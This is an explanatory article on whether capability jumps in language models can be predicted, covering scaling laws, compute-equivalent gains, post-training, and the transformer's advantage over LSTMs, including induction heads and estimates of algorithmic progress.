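# Predicting capability jumps from new architectures and fine-tuning in language models

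## Scaling laws, post-training and what counts as a jump

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its predictions improve fairly regularly as developers use more computation to train it, and since about 2020 developers have relied on that regularity to plan ever larger models. Some of the biggest gains came instead from new network designs or extra training. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new network design. In 2022, OpenAI gave a small amount of extra training to a descendant of GPT-3, its large 2020 model, and released the result as ChatGPT. Whether anyone could have predicted such gains from earlier trends depends on what the trends measured and which part of the gain is being considered.

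### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A token given a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to that average before dividing by the number of tokens, and one given 1% contributes 4.6. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each of them the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the loss.

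A network's architecture is which computations it performs and how they connect. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOPs by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

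The first stage of training, and usually by far the largest, is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training covers everything that follows. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. The ratings can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

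Post-training used to be very cheap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques and put the cost of fine-tuning at typically under 1% of the original training cost. Developers have since relied much more on post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains after January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation when models are used.

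### The scaling law

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss of transformers falls along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grow. A basic form of the law for compute, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets it out, is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with C FLOPs. E is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets how far the curve sits above E, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows.

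Take some invented numbers: E = 1.8, a = 100 and α = 0.1.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Gap to the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| 10^21 | 0.79 | 2.59 |
| 10^22 | 0.63 | 2.43 |
| 10^23 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap to the floor by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Halving the gap takes 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times the compute. The invented exponent of 0.1 is realistic. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on small modern transformers, with a floor of about 1.9. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the gap falls along a straight line with slope −α, which is why people are so tempted to extrapolate these laws.

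Scaling laws have to be fitted with care. The two most influential studies, by Kaplan's group and by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, disagreed about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Small models are also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one.

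A more basic limit is that a fitted curve describes only one recipe, with its architecture, its data and its way of dividing the compute. Another recipe has its own a and α, and the formula does not predict when someone will invent it.

### From loss to test scores

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can fix a program or answer a chemistry question. They measure this with downstream scores, meaning results on tasks and benchmarks. Loss averages over every token, including many easy ones, while a benchmark tests a few skills and often gives no credit for a near miss. A benchmark score can therefore barely move and then rise sharply even when the underlying improvement is gradual. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right, and suppose for simplicity that errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 50%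 of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Researchers still dispute how much of this pattern comes from the way the abilities are scored.

Test scores follow irregular trends often enough to matter for forecasting. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tied test scores to pre-training loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped late, scattered widely or followed no trend. The same task could also behave differently between experiments. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one group's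 experiments and an up-and-down one in another's, although the two groups used several of the same training texts. The sample covers two research projects and models far smaller than today's largest, so the 39% figure may not hold elsewhere, but it is low enough to make predicting a particular skill from loss unreliable.

A model's loss helps predict its abilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If that holds, a better architecture lets a base model reach a given loss with less compute, but doesn't change the relationship between loss and abilities. The finding doesn't help predict the effects of post-training, which uses different data and objectives.

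### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten more on a reading test, so researchers convert both into compute. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the number of times as much compute the old method would need to match its result. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a model that needs three times as much compute with the old method to reach the same loss, which is a gain of 3. In the table above, a new method that reached a loss of 2.59 with 10^20 FLOPs would have a gain of 10. The curve is so flat that small differences in loss correspond to large multiples of compute.

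A gain figure means little unless we know what was measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences. They found a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many standard language benchmarks. They took their figures from published results and often could give only a lower bound, but errors in the estimates could not plausibly explain so large a difference.

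Measuring an efficiency gain also requires a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of transformers that share the same improved design and use increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### When a gain counts as a jump

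A capability jump is a gain larger than the trend among earlier models would predict, so anyone claiming a jump needs to show that trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years early it came at the previous rate of progress. For example, if the last record was 600 units, progress had been 2 units a year, and an invention reached 800 units five years later, the gain of 200 units would equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since only five years had passed, the invention would have come 95 years early.

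Whether a change counts as a jump depends heavily on the curve used to extend the earlier trend. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. A hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, removes all eleven. The choice of measure can matter just as much. Nuclear weapons came about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per unit of cost.

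The same thing happens with language models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, compares trend lines for four measures of ability. Three of them show a break in trend with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These three are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is Epoch AI's single score computed from many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. On these three measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

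On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fits best. The result may differ because this benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a modest break.

The measured size of a jump depends on the units as well as the models. Plotted over time, the ECI rises in roughly a straight line while METR's horizon, in hours, curves upward, although both describe much the same models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if ability really grew in proportion to the horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it, which is absurd. A benchmark can usually show which of two models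 is better, but a statement about how much better should name the scale.

### Three ways off the trend

A change of method can lower the curve by a constant factor, which reduces a and leaves α unchanged. Suppose the new method has the same effect as tripling the compute at every scale. With the invented numbers above, the gap to the floor is then about 10% smaller at both 10^18 and 10^26 FLOPs. This is the convenient case, because a developer who knows the factor is constant can measure it on one small model. Many refinements of the transformer seem to work like this. Gundlach and colleagues compared a transformer built from early components with a modern one and found nearly equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093.

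A change can instead make the curve steeper by raising α. Suppose the old and new methods perform equally well at 10^18 FLOPs, with exponents of 0.10 and 0.12. The old method would need 4 times as much compute to match the new one at 10^21 FLOPs, and about 16 times as much at 10^24. A laboratory that compared them only at 10^18 would see no difference and might drop the new method. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in this way. Detecting such a gain early requires testing at several sizes and estimating the slopes precisely, because a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the prediction at a million times the compute.

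Faster progress over time is weaker evidence of a capability jump than it seems, because compute budgets also grow. Performance can improve faster each year while its slope against compute stays the same.

In the remaining case, the loss curve doesn't change. The model already has all or most of an ability that the test hasn't shown, and elicitation, through a better prompt or light training, brings it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers, without any retraining, once users prompted them to work step by step.

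How much room there is for this varies by skill. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores from thousands of post-trained models and estimated, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that only about the top 2% exceed. Base models already come close to that score on MMLU-Pro, largely a test of knowledge, but fall well short of it on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions. The shortfall is an upper limit on what elicitation explains, because post-training can also teach a model new abilities, and the final score doesn't distinguish the two.

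### What a forecast has to get right

A forecaster can be right about one aspect of a jump and badly wrong about another. Four questions separate these aspects. For each, only evidence from before the result counts, because almost any gain looks predictable after someone has fitted a curve to it.

- Was the direction foreseeable? There had to be good reason to think that the change would help at all, such as a small experiment or a success in a neighboring field.
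- Was the size? A constant-factor gain is the easiest to estimate in advance. A change of slope invites underestimates from anyone who tests only small models.
- Was the timing? A scaling law can give the loss for a planned budget, and a company knows roughly when it will have the chips. The date of an invention is another matter, and so is the date on which a company decides to release a model it already has.
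- Was the affected skill? Someone who predicts the loss to two decimal places may still have no idea whether the next model will be able to add large numbers or write a working program.

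## How the transformer made larger language models worth training

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from the 1990s. They were still improving when Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, cut the best single-model perplexity on a billion-word benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss per word fell from 3.94 to 3.40. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted better LSTMs, not their replacement by the transformer, which one of the five authors, Noam Shazeer, helped to develop a year later.

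### How an LSTM reads text

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. At each step it combines the state with the new token to compute the next state, and it predicts the next token from that. In an LSTM the state has two parts: a cell c, which carries information over longer stretches, and an output h. For token number t, the network does the following:

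1. From the new token and the previous output, it computes three "gates", which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and a list g of candidate values to store.
2. It multiplies the old cell by the forget gate f, multiplies the candidates by the input gate i, and adds the two results: c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g.
3. It squashes the new cell to values between −1 and 1 and multiplies by the output gate o: h(t) = o·tanh(c(t)).

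To predict "were" instead of "was" after "The keys that Maria left on the table", the network has to preserve the information that "keys" is plural through six more words. If one entry of the cell stores that information and its forget gate stays at 0.99, 94% of the stored value remains after six steps, 37% after 100, and practically nothing after 1,000. Training can push the gate closer to 1, but the same few numbers also have to hold everything else that might matter later.

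Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a network with a fixed-size state can't reliably copy a random text containing more information than the state can store. By their estimate, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice, LSTMs fail well below this limit because they don't learn to use their state's full capacity. When Jelassi and colleagues trained an LSTM with about 40 million parameters to copy strings of random letters, it learned to copy short strings but not strings of 300 letters, which contain about 1,400 bits and would fit in 45 32-bit numbers.

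The other limitation is training speed. An LSTM can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, plus another 1,000 in reverse order to work out how to adjust the parameters. Adding processors doesn't reduce the number of consecutive steps. Graphics chips (GPUs) are fast because they do many multiplications at once. Developers can use more of this capacity by processing many texts in parallel, but with long texts the chips run out of memory.

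### Self-attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design that relies on attention, a calculation that lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. Attention already existed, mostly as an addition to recurrent networks for translation. The new idea was to remove the recurrent part, in which each step depends on the one before.

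For every token, the network multiplies the token's current representation by three learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine which positions exchange information, and the value is the information that passes between them. Stacking the vectors of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V gives the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total.

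The calculation for "she", the last token of "Maria said she", uses the query (2, 0, 2, 0). The numbers are invented, and d = 4.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | (10, 0) |
| said | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 10) |
| she | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (5, 5) |

The output for "she" is the weighted sum of the values, about (9.0, 1.0). Most of it comes from "Maria", which helps the model work out who "she" is.

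Without the division by √d, "Maria" would have had a weight of 0.98. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two random vectors has a variance of d, so vectors with many components produce large scores. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes to the parameters hardly affect the weights, which probably makes learning slow.

The position of "said" uses the same calculation with its own query, but a language model blocks it from using "she" by setting that score to minus infinity. Otherwise the model could copy the word it has to predict. A transformer layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. The standard model in the 2017 paper had eight heads per layer, with d = 64. With a single head, its translations scored 0.9 points below the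 best setting. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the model also adds a signal for each token's position.

### Two advantages and a cost

The calculation for "she" doesn't depend on the result for "said" from the same layer. A transformer can therefore process all positions of a training text together in a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of work GPUs do best. The layers still have to run in order, so a 12-layer transformer takes 12 steps to process a text of 1,000 tokens, while a single LSTM layer takes 1,000. The model also learns from a prediction at every position in the same pass. This parallel processing speeds up training, when the whole text already exists, but a transformer still generates new text one token at a time.

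The transformer's direct access to earlier tokens is a separate advantage. If "Maria" is 1,000 tokens back, a single attention step can reach it, while an LSTM has to preserve the information through 1,000 state updates. Convolutional networks, which combine neighboring positions, already allowed parallel training before the transformer, but they needed more operations to relate words that were further apart. In ConvS2S, a strong translation system from 2017, the number of operations grew in proportion to the distance.

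Later designs help show what direct access contributes. Mamba, from 2023, has a fixed-size state like an LSTM, but developers can train it in parallel. Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learned to copy strings from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state networks. They also put a phone book in the prompt and asked existing Mamba models and Pythia, a family of transformers, for one person's number. Pythia did far better at similar sizes, even though Mamba had the lower loss on ordinary text. This is an exception to the earlier finding that models with the same training data and loss have about the same abilities. Looking up details in a long prompt is a small part of predicting ordinary text, so a network can be bad at it and still have a low loss.

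Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. For n tokens, the work per layer grows as n²·d, where d is now the width of the whole layer, compared with n·d² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes about n/d times as much work as recurrence. With the 2017 paper's width of 512, that is about a tenth as much for a 50-token sentence but about ten times as much for a 5,000-token document. The growth hardly mattered in early language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* used contexts of 1,024 tokens and leaves the length-dependent part out of its compute estimates because it was a small fraction of the total. It matters a great deal for whole books or large programs. When generating text, a transformer also has to keep information about every earlier token in memory, while a recurrent network's state stays the same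 size.

### Early comparisons with older designs

Vaswani and colleagues tested their design on translation. They trained it on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French, using a single machine with eight GPUs. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for German:

| Model | BLEU | Training compute (FLOPs) |
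|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Best earlier combination of models | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, standard size | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The standard transformer beat every earlier system after 12 hours of training, using about a third as much compute as the least compute-intensive competitor in the table. The large model trained for three and a half days. But on the French test, the standard model scored 38.1, below several older systems. The large model scored 41.8 according to the abstract and 41.0 according to the main text. Both figures beat every earlier single model, but only the higher one beats the best earlier combination of models, which scored 41.3. The large model used a fifth as much compute as the best earlier single model.

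The compute figures are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an estimated speed per chip. Time a chip spent waiting therefore counted almost the same as time it spent working, so the figures reflect both how many operations each design needed and how well it suited the hardware.

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI compared a transformer with an LSTM in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced the first GPT model. They pre-trained a 12-layer transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each of a range of language tasks. When they repeated the procedure with a single-layer LSTM of 2,048 units, the average score across eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1.

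The drop varied widely by task. Scores fell from 45.4 to 30.3 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and from 82.0 to 71.8 on rating how similar two sentences are. They fell by less than a point on telling positive reviews from negative ones, and the LSTM did slightly better on one test of recognizing paraphrases. A forecaster who knew the average drop in advance would still have been badly wrong about most individual tasks.

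This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the models also differed in size. By the usual formulas, an LSTM layer of that width has roughly a third as many parameters as GPT's twelve layers, and a bigger LSTM might have closed part of the gap. Having only one layer was probably not a great handicap, since Gundlach and colleagues later found that single-layer LSTMs did better than two-layer ones in their experiments. Pre-training also mattered more than the choice of network, as a transformer without it averaged 59.9, well below the pre-trained LSTM.

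*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same data with the same context length. It compared them by number of parameters, so hardware speed didn't affect the result. It also measured the loss at each position in the text. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on early tokens but leveled off after fewer than 100, while the transformers' predictions kept improving with more context. About nine tenths of the positions in a 1,024-token text lie beyond that point, so they largely determine the average loss.

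These results help explain why larger models became a better investment. A company could spread a transformer's training over many chips, and the model used the long texts it was trained on. LSTMs also improved with size, but more slowly.

### Induction heads

Transformers can also pick up a pattern from the text they are given without any change to their parameters, an ability usually called in-context learning. It became famous with GPT-3, which could perform new tasks after a few examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), traced part of this ability to a specific arrangement of attention heads.

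Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and, several paragraphs later, "Dr" appears again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Okafor":

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position puts most of its weight on the token just before and copies information from it. The position of "Okafor" now contains the information that "Dr" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the query at the second "Dr" matches keys at positions that follow a "Dr". It therefore matches "Okafor".
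3. The later head, called the induction head, copies the value from that position and raises the probability of "Okafor".

An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the key at "Okafor" has to include information about the previous token, and only an earlier layer can put it there. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared together in training. An LSTM has no equivalent way to go back to an exact position in the text.

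Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In the larger models, the difference was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and hardly developed in-context learning.

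The change was large enough to make a visible bump in the loss curve, which is rare. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two further experiments support a causal link. In the first, the researchers changed the attention formula so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. In the second, they switched off individual heads in small models and found that nearly all the in-context learning in attention-only models came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models and had only about 15 training snapshots of each, so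 other circuits that form at the same time could be responsible for much of the effect in those models.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also shows a conspicuous lump in its scaling curve where the best network for the compute budget changes from one layer to two, and it excludes one-layer networks from its fit. Induction heads are a plausible explanation for the lump, but one-layer networks also lack every other combination of heads across layers.

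The choice of measure matters here too, because a falling loss over the course of a text is different from solving a new task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads do both jobs. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads had about the same effect as switching off random heads. Switching off function vector heads seriously hurt performance.

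Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and they saw no case of the reverse. They speculate that learning the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. Induction heads remain important for tasks closer to plain repetition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

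The abrupt change turns out to be quite predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads appear:

N ≈ 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of texts the model processes between parameter updates, and C is the length of each text in tokens. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 410 million for 512 such texts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with observations for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The heads never formed when the texts had 16 tokens or fewer, or when the data had too few repeated word pairs.

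A sudden change inside a model can therefore have a regular cause, and developers can sometimes calculate before training when the change will happen. But the researchers already knew which circuit to look for, and the formula doesn't predict what a model will be able to do once it has the circuit.

### What the 2017 paper claimed

Vaswani and colleagues claimed that the transformer translated better than earlier systems, trained faster and made better use of parallel hardware. They argued that short paths between distant words make long-range connections easier to learn. They also reported that the transformer could work out the grammatical structure of English sentences. A four-layer transformer trained on only 40,000 sentences scored 91.3 on this task, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network. They planned to apply the transformer to images, audio and video, reduce the computation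 attention needs for long inputs, and make text generation less sequential.

"Attention Is All You Need" made no claims about general-purpose language models or learning from examples in a prompt. Its largest model had 213 million parameters. The paper did report that bigger models were better. In its development tests, a model with 28 million parameters scored 24.5 BLEU, one with 65 million scored 25.8, and the largest scored 26.4. The paper fitted no curve to these results. Other settings also changed between the models, so a curve would have been of little use for predicting how a model a thousand times larger would perform.

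A careful reader of "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017 could have predicted that transformers would do well on other language tasks, particularly those with long texts. The paper explains why they should, and Radford and colleagues acted on that expectation within about a year. To predict the size of the gain, the reader would have needed the same comparison with LSTMs at several levels of compute, which the paper doesn't include.

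## How far the transformer departed from earlier trends

The best evidence on the trend before the transformer comes from a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how the error of neural networks falls as their training data grow. The paper came out about six months after the transformer but includes no transformers, so it shows what a forecaster could have learned from older designs.

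### What recurrent networks led people to expect

For language, the Baidu team trained LSTMs with two and four layers, along with recurrent highway networks, another recurrent design. The training sets ranged from 0.1% to 40% of the billion-word benchmark, and for each one the team searched for the best model size. The loss followed a power law with no visible floor:

L(D) = a·D^(−0.066)

D is the number of training words. Each doubling of the data cut the loss by about 4.5%.

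The designs differed in the coefficient a but had nearly the same exponent. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones and improved at the same rate. In models that predicted characters instead of words, a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) lowered the curve by about 5% and left its slope almost unchanged. Two quite different speech recognition networks also had the same slope. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs shift the curve without making it steeper.

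If that is right, researchers can compare designs on a small dataset and expect the same relative advantage on a large one. For example, on this curve, a design that lowers the loss by 5% helps as much as training on about 2.2 times as much data, whether the dataset has ten million words or ten billion. Hestness and colleagues recommended such small tests, provided the dataset is large enough for the power law to hold. They wrote that the potential improvements in language modeling would be "immense" if anyone knew how to improve the exponent, which would make the curve steeper, but they had found nothing that did.

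In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, three members of the team, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), later used these curves to forecast what it would take to reach a loss of 2.48 per word, close to estimates of the lowest possible loss for English. The best result so far, by their account, was 3.37. The LSTM curve implied 100 times as much data, or 77 billion words, and a model with 23.8 billion parameters. A single pass through the data would have taken one chip of the time about 84 years. They urged chip designers to do more for recurrent networks and cautioned that changes of architecture are very difficult to predict.

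A forecaster who relied on this work would have expected a new architecture to reduce the data or compute needed by a fixed proportion, and would have thought a small model was enough to measure the reduction. However, every language model in the 2017 study was recurrent, so its conclusion about language had not been tested on other architectures.

### LSTMs and transformers at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues compared the slopes directly. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text, using 128-token passages and 40 training tokens per parameter. The LSTMs had one layer, following earlier research on models of similar size. For each architecture, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula for the best rate.

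For the comparison, they took the lowest loss that each architecture had reached at every level of compute from 10^16 FLOPs upward. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

The transformer's curve is steeper, which contradicts the rule from 2017. The LSTM's 0.067 is close to the 0.066 from Hestness and colleagues only by coincidence, because they varied data instead of compute and did not subtract a floor.

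LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Models with these losses are weak, since a loss of 4.4 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1%. Extending both curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a compute gain of about 77 times.

Gundlach and colleagues also extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for training budgets in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and improvements with a constant effect contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture accounts for 72% of the total.

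The factor of 2.6 is small partly because improvements overlap. When the researchers measured the benefits of modern transformer components separately, the results for four of them multiplied to 3.55. When they replaced all four with early versions at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to how a Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured gains can therefore badly overestimate the total.

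### Why the gain grows with compute

Suppose the gap to the floor is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. When the old method uses C FLOPs, the new method reaches the same loss with a smaller budget C′, where

b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C is raised to the power of zero, so the gain is constant, as Hestness and colleagues expected. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with C.

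If the exponents are α = 0.07 and β = 0.09, each tenfold increase in the old method's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.67, since 1 − 0.07/0.09 is about 0.22. A gain of 10 when the old method uses 10^17 FLOPs would therefore grow to about 16.7 at 10^18 FLOPs.

| Old method's compute (FLOPs) | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 10 |
| 10^18 | 6.0 × 10^16 | 17 |
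| 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 46 |
| 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 129 |

A laboratory that measured the gain of 10 and assumed it was constant would be wrong by a factor of 13 in the last row.

Developers usually know the budget for the model they are about to train with the new method. As a function of that budget, the gain grows faster, in proportion to C′^(β/α−1). In this example, it rises by a factor of 1.93 for each tenfold increase in the budget.

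### Other estimates of the transformer's gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results instead of new experiments. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a later publication date also lowers the loss. Adding a term for transformers gave a gain of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). Epoch AI, which led the study, equates this with almost two years of progress.

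Ho and colleagues' formula lets transformers lower the loss by a fixed percentage but gives every architecture the same exponents, so it can't represent a difference in slope. The estimated gain hardly changes with scale, rising only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOPs to 7.2 at 10^25. They also tried formulas with different or changing exponents, which predicted held-out results almost as well. The historical data were too noisy to distinguish clearly between a lower curve and a steeper one.

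Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50, based on the translation results in "Attention Is All You Need". Both ends of the range come from comparing a transformer with a combination of several convolutional networks, and combining models takes a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy. The transformer used only about six times less compute than the best earlier single model on the German test. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the gain over an LSTM in language modeling.

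| Study | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, transformers against other designs | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation, transformers against combined convolutional networks | 20 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM against transformer at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same at a loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to 2017 budgets | about 77 |
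| Gundlach and colleagues | Early transformer, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 352 |

Gundlach and colleagues also credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60 for the switch to transformers, which makes the two studies look closer than they are. But Ho and colleagues were quoting a figure of 61 from earlier work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared a transformer with a 2014 network on English-to-French translation.

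### How one switch can look like years of progress

In their best-known result, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. They warned that their data contained no direct example of a gain that large, and that the benefits of a new method may depend on scale.

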